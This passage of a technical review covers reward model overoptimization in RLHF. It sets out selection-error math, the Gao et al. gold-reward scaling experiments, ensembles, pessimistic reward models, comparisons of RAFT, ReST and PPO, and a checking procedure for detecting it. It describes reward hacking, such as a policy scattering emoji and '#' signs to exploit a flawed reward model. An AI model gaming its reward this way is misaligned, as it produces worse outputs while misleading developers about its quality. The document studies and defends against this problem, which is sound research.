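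Forward KL also worked better than reverse KL as the anchor. The difference in their gradients may explain this. When the model has nearly dropped a token that the reference model uses, forward KL pushes the token's logit back up with a strength close to the reference probability. The gradient of reverse KL is multiplied by the token's current probability, so it shrinks toward zero as the model drops the token.

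For full training of Llama-2-7B, the anchor added only 24% to the training time but raised memory from 39 to 88 gigabytes, because the reference model has to stay loaded. DAPO, the online method, scored about the same (42.3%) but took 21.6 hours instead of 0.65. With low-rank adapters, switching the adapter off turns the trained model back into the reference model, so one copy can supply both sets of probabilities. That version needed 41 gigabytes and reached 39.5%. Any team that trains adapters can measure KL the same way, without loading a second model.

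## Detecting overoptimization of the reward model

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both kinds of response. Both also raise the reward curve, so detecting overoptimization requires judging responses by something other than the reward model.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest-scoring of 32 responses is on average 2.07 standard deviations, or about 2.9 points, above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so on average only half of this gain, about 1.5 points, is true quality. Selecting on true quality itself would have raised it by 2.07 points.

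This imaginary reward model would rank two responses correctly 75% of the time, about as often as the 3-billion-parameter reward model in the RAFT experiments agreed with human labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normal, the real share of any gain in score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

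Under this rule, more selection always raises true quality, but it raises the score more. The best of 1,000 responses would have a score 4.6 points above average and a true quality 2.3 points above average. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses.

### How PPO finds responses the reward model has never seen

A reward model learns from a limited range of text, often written by the reference model or a similar model. Outside that range, its scores are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on responses in which longer answers are always better. It will keep rewarding length after added length stops helping.

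Best-of-$K$ selection multiplies the probability of any response by at most $K$. If the reference model writes a strange response once in a million attempts, best-of-32 will return it at most 32 times in a million. PPO has no such limit, because each update starts from the latest policy. A strange pattern that gets a high score can become slightly more common with every batch until it appears in most responses. The policy can also reach such a pattern through intermediate steps, each scoring slightly higher than the last.

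RAFT is in between. One round of best-of-8 has a limit of 8, but 15 exact rounds have a limit of $8^{15}$, or about 35 trillion, which is too high to offer practical protection.

### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would require new ratings at many points in training. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$K$ sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

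In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, measured from the starting policy, and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. A larger proxy reward model lowers $b$, so the decline starts later and is gentler. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mainly to responses outside the reward model's training range, and the gap between $a$ and the slope of the proxy score to ordinary selection error.

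Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best of K | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at d = | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| The whole gain is lost at | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

If best-of-$K$ peaked at $K = 32$, for example, it would lose all its gain only at about $K = 60{,}000$. The best-of-$K$ curve has strong support in this setting, because the team chose its form from data up to $K = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction at $K = 60{,}000$. The PPO curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

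PPO used far more KL than best-of-$K$ for the same change in gold score, both while the score was rising and while it was falling. A comparison at equal KL therefore makes PPO look inefficient at first and robust later. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. PPO initially needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. KL is useful for following one run, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how much different methods have optimized.

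Several results bear on how to spend a budget:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size.
- Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while four times as much data helped substantially.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.
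- A KL penalty in PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It didn't raise the gold score available at a given KL.

Gao and colleagues caution that the last result may depend on PPO's settings, most of which they left at their defaults. Unlike human raters, the gold model labels every pair consistently. It also shares an architecture with the proxies, so the gold model and the proxies may make some of the same mistakes. Human preferences could be harder to approximate.

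### What later experiments changed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the basic pattern with public models. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Both best-of-$K$ and PPO overoptimized a single reward model. For PPO with noisy labels, a KL coefficient of 0.2 prevented overoptimization but noticeably reduced the final gold score.

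High KL doesn't always mean poor quality, however. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. One PPO policy drifted 114 nats from the reference model and still beat the human-written summaries in 40.8% of comparisons. Another, which used an ordinary reward model without a penalty, drifted 193 nats and won only 7.2%. The difference lay mainly in the reward model, so a KL threshold from one project may not suit another.

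The success of a KL penalty in these experiments is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings. With the penalty, Xu and colleagues' ordinary reward model gave a win rate of 40.2% at a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats. The penalty may have helped only by stopping the policy before the decline, and a good earlier checkpoint from the run without a penalty might have done as well.

Overoptimization also occurs in offline training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which offline preference methods such as DPO lost more quality than online methods as KL grew. DPO doesn't query a separate reward model, but it learns an implicit one from the same limited comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues found that it can also shift probability to text outside the dataset, which no preference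 label covers. In the offline preference training described in *RePO* (2025), the margin between winning and losing responses kept growing when the filter let most pairs through. The paper treats this growth as a sign of overoptimization.

### Is weighted fine-tuning less exposed?

When the weights are positive, training on a fixed dataset can directly reinforce only the responses in it, which avoids this problem in DPO. But if some of those responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, the outcome depends heavily on the rule used to set the weights.

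Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a worthless feature that lifts its score to six standard deviations above the mean. All other scores follow a normal distribution. If training fits each round exactly, the flawed responses get the following share of the total weight:

| Rule | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Positive advantage | 1.5% | – |
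| Positive advantage used twice, as in A-LoL | 6.7% | – |
| Best of 32 | 3.1% | 64% |
| Exponential, β = 1 standard deviation | 20% | 96% |
| Exponential, β = half a standard deviation | 96% | over 99.9% |

(The A-LoL row leaves out the importance weight.) Ranking limits the damage in one round, because an exploit that scores six standard deviations above the mean counts no more than any other winning response. Repeating the process removes most of this protection, since the second round starts with a model that already produces the exploit 31 times as often. Exponential weights have no such limit unless a team caps them. With β at one standard deviation, a cap of 20 would reduce the exploit's share of the total weight in the first round from 20% to 1.2%.

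In an early RAFT experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began to put both in random places. The team noticed because the diversity of the selected responses dropped quickly. They then cleaned or deleted the affected examples before fine-tuning. Researchers can in principle inspect PPO's samples too, but RAFT pauses between selection and training, which makes it easy to add a filter.

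Exponential weights are also sensitive to the scale of the reward scores. Dong and colleagues' reward model was overconfident when it strongly preferred one response. Suppose a reward model predicts that people will prefer one response 95% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. At $\beta = 1$, exponential weights give that response 19 times the weight of the other, instead of 5.7 times. RAFT would select the same response in either case.

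Restarting each round from the original model can also limit accumulated errors. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a method that samples from the latest model but always fine-tunes the base model on the resulting data, to reduce overfitting and drift. Restarting wouldn't remove an exploit already present in those samples. The method used right-or-wrong rewards for problem solving, which leave less room for exploiting errors than a learned preference score does.

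### What the A-LoL, RAFT and APA papers measured

Much of the evidence on weighted fine-tuning can't settle the question, because many papers test the model with the reward model that trained it:

| Method | Scorer in training | Other checks | Did the check follow training over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-LoL | 1.4B reward model | 6.5B reward model, GPT-4, people | No, only the best checkpoints |
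| RAFT, main test | 3B reward model | GPT-4 and people, on 100 prompts | No |
| RAFT, appendix | 124M and 1.3B reward models | 3B reward model | Yes |
| APA | One reward model per task | GPT-4, on one dataset | No |
| ReST | Translation-quality model | People, word overlap with references | At several stages |

A-LoL has the best final check of the three main methods. Its two reward models both come from the OpenAssistant project, so they may share some errors, which makes the human and GPT-4 ratings more important. But Baheti and colleagues don't show the second reward model's score throughout training, so readers can't tell whether it peaked before the chosen checkpoint.

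Dong and colleagues ran a small direct comparison of RAFT and PPO. They trained with two weak reward models, based on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, and used their usual 3-billion-parameter model as the gold scorer. RAFT used $K = 16$. Both methods overoptimized. With the 124-million-parameter proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both the proxy and gold scores, but its gold score then fell sharply. With the larger proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller.

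The comparison suggests that RAFT can gain more from a poor reward model before quality drops, if training is stopped in time. It doesn't show that RAFT overoptimizes less, because the gold scorer was itself an imperfect reward model and the team plotted scores against training time instead of KL. Tajwar and colleagues also measured gold reward for RWR, but they did so to test the value of fresh samples, not to track how quality declines under continued optimization.

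None of these experiments is enough to rank RWR, AWR or RAFT against PPO on overoptimization. A convincing test would start every method from the same model, use proxy reward models trained on a gold scorer's labels, and run several seeds well past the peak in gold score. It would also compare peak gold scores across methods, since KL means different things under different methods.

### RAFT's reward-noise test

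RAFT's appendix also contains a test with random noise in the reward. Dong and colleagues ran RAFT with $K = 32$ and PPO under three conditions:

1. Every score gets normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. For 20% of prompts, all the scores shift by the same random amount, between −0.75 and 1, and each also gets normal noise.
3. The same kind of shift and noise applies to 20% of individual responses.

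When trained with noisy rewards, RAFT reached nearly the same noiseless reward as it did when trained without noise. PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower noiseless reward, and when the noise included a shift, it converged to a different model. The shift suits RAFT especially well because moving all scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change their order.

The selection formula gives a similar result. The best-of-8 and best-of-32 rewards in the RAFT experiments suggest that scores for one prompt had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would therefore reduce the gain from selection by only about a fifth. Later rounds can recover some of this loss.

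Random noise is a much easier problem than a systematic flaw, though, because a policy can learn that emoji always raise the score but can't learn to exploit an error that changes every time. The test also put PPO at a disadvantage by omitting the reward recentring that Dong and colleagues normally used to stabilise it. Its results are evidence that RAFT tolerates noisy scoring, but not direct evidence about overoptimization.

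### Reward scores and human ratings in ReST

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, compared reward with human judgement more closely. They tested ReST, a method related to RAFT, on machine translation. In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, which are added to the original dataset. An Improve step fine-tunes the model only on translations that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with a higher threshold each time.

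On a German-to-English dataset, the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100 was:

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.9 |
| ReST, 1 Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, 1 Grow step, 4 Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, 2 Grow steps, 3 Improve steps each | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

People then rated the translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, so part of the improvement was real, but the human ranking of the versions didn't match the ranking by reward. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that people preferred the translations after one Grow step, even though a second step raised the reward further. They found that the reward model generalised worse as the policy moved away from the model that had produced the original data.

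A ReST model reached the highest possible reward, above the human reference translations, when given 200 samples per sentence at test time. At that point the reward can't measure further progress, which is a good reason to read the output. The version of ReST with a KL term and a learned value function did well in the human ratings, although plain supervised training on the filtered data got a higher reward. This is consistent with the idea that limiting drift reduces overoptimization, though the value function may also have contributed.

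PPO's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest this may be reward hacking. But PPO's reward rose by only 0.7 points, so the run may just have gone badly. The finding about Grow steps is more useful because it is based on human ratings and a comparison between versions of the same method.

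### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine them: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - c\,\text{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

where $c$ sets the size of the penalty. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimization in both cases. The mean failed to prevent it with noisy labels, since one badly mistaken model can still pull up the average.

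These percentages compare final scores, after the single models had been overoptimized. A team that stops optimizing when the gold score peaks would gain less. In PPO, the two cautious rules kept more of the reward and needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, compared with 0.2 for a single model.

The reward models should differ because averaging reduces only the errors they don't share. In the earlier example, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the true gain of best-of-32 from 1.46 to 1.89, but only to 1.64 if half of each model's error variance were common to all five. Training the models on the same labels with different seeds is unlikely to remove a bias in those labels.

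Ensembles suit weighted fine-tuning because a team can score the dataset with one reward model at a time instead of keeping them all in memory. Before comparing scores across models, the team needs to give them a common zero point, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the lowest score may always come from the model with the lowest offset.

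Xu and colleagues fine-tune a single reward model to be pessimistic about responses that win a best-of-64 selection. One term in the loss lowers the winners' scores relative to ordinary responses, and a second keeps the model accurate on the human comparisons. Overrated responses can then lose their high scores, while responses that the human comparisons support should keep more of theirs.

An independent language model judged the resulting summaries against human-written ones. The figures are win rates in percent:

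| Selection | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Best of 32 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Best of 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Best of 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 36.0 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 7.2 | 40.8 |

Pessimism helped best-of-$K$ at every size. The ordinary model's results hadn't started to fall at $K = 128$, so the improvement came from better selection rather than from preventing a visible decline. In PPO, pessimism removed the need for a penalty but raised the best win rate by only 0.6 points. The experiments don't include a model fine-tuned on the selected responses, so the benefit for RAFT is plausible but untested there.

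A better reward model also helps directly. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that, of the reward models it compared under PPO, one that reasons before judging led to the highest win rate. Its evaluation also included a separate oracle score, which is sensible when the reward model itself is being tested.

New human labels can correct the reward model's errors as they appear. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting ratings of the latest policy's output between Grow steps and updating the reward model with them. If the PPO curve keeps the same constants each time, splitting a run into $k$ equal parts and refreshing the reward model between them adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. At the original peak, splitting the run in two would increase the gain by 69%. This estimate is optimistic, because Gao and colleagues derived the formula under simplified assumptions and expect it to fail for very short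 parts.

### A checking procedure

1. Set aside a second scorer before training, preferably one with a different base model and different preference data. Test both scorers on human comparisons that neither has seen. A strong language model that compares pairs of responses can serve if no second reward model is available.
2. Choose a few hundred held-out prompts and keep them, along with the sampling settings, fixed for the whole run. At each checkpoint, generate new responses and record both scores, KL, length and diversity.
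3. Plot both scores against KL. A widening gap is normal, since selection always favours some error. The warning sign is a second score that levels off or falls while the training score rises.
4. Read the responses with the largest weights, or RAFT's selected winners, next to a random sample from the same batch. Look for features that are common only among the winners. With fixed data, do this before training starts.
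5. Compare scores among responses of similar length. If the gain disappears, the model has mostly learned to write longer or shorter answers.
6. Keep the checkpoint at the peak of the second score, and train a little past it to make sure that the peak is real. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.05. A smaller drop could be noise.
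7. Ask people to compare the chosen checkpoint with the reference model, without telling them which is which. Choosing among many checkpoints also selects for errors in the second scorer, so its score at the peak is slightly too high.

For A-LoL, most of the checking happens before the single training pass, when a team can inspect the entire weighted dataset. RAFT and APA need checks after every few rounds, because each new batch can contain a reward model exploit that earlier batches didn't.
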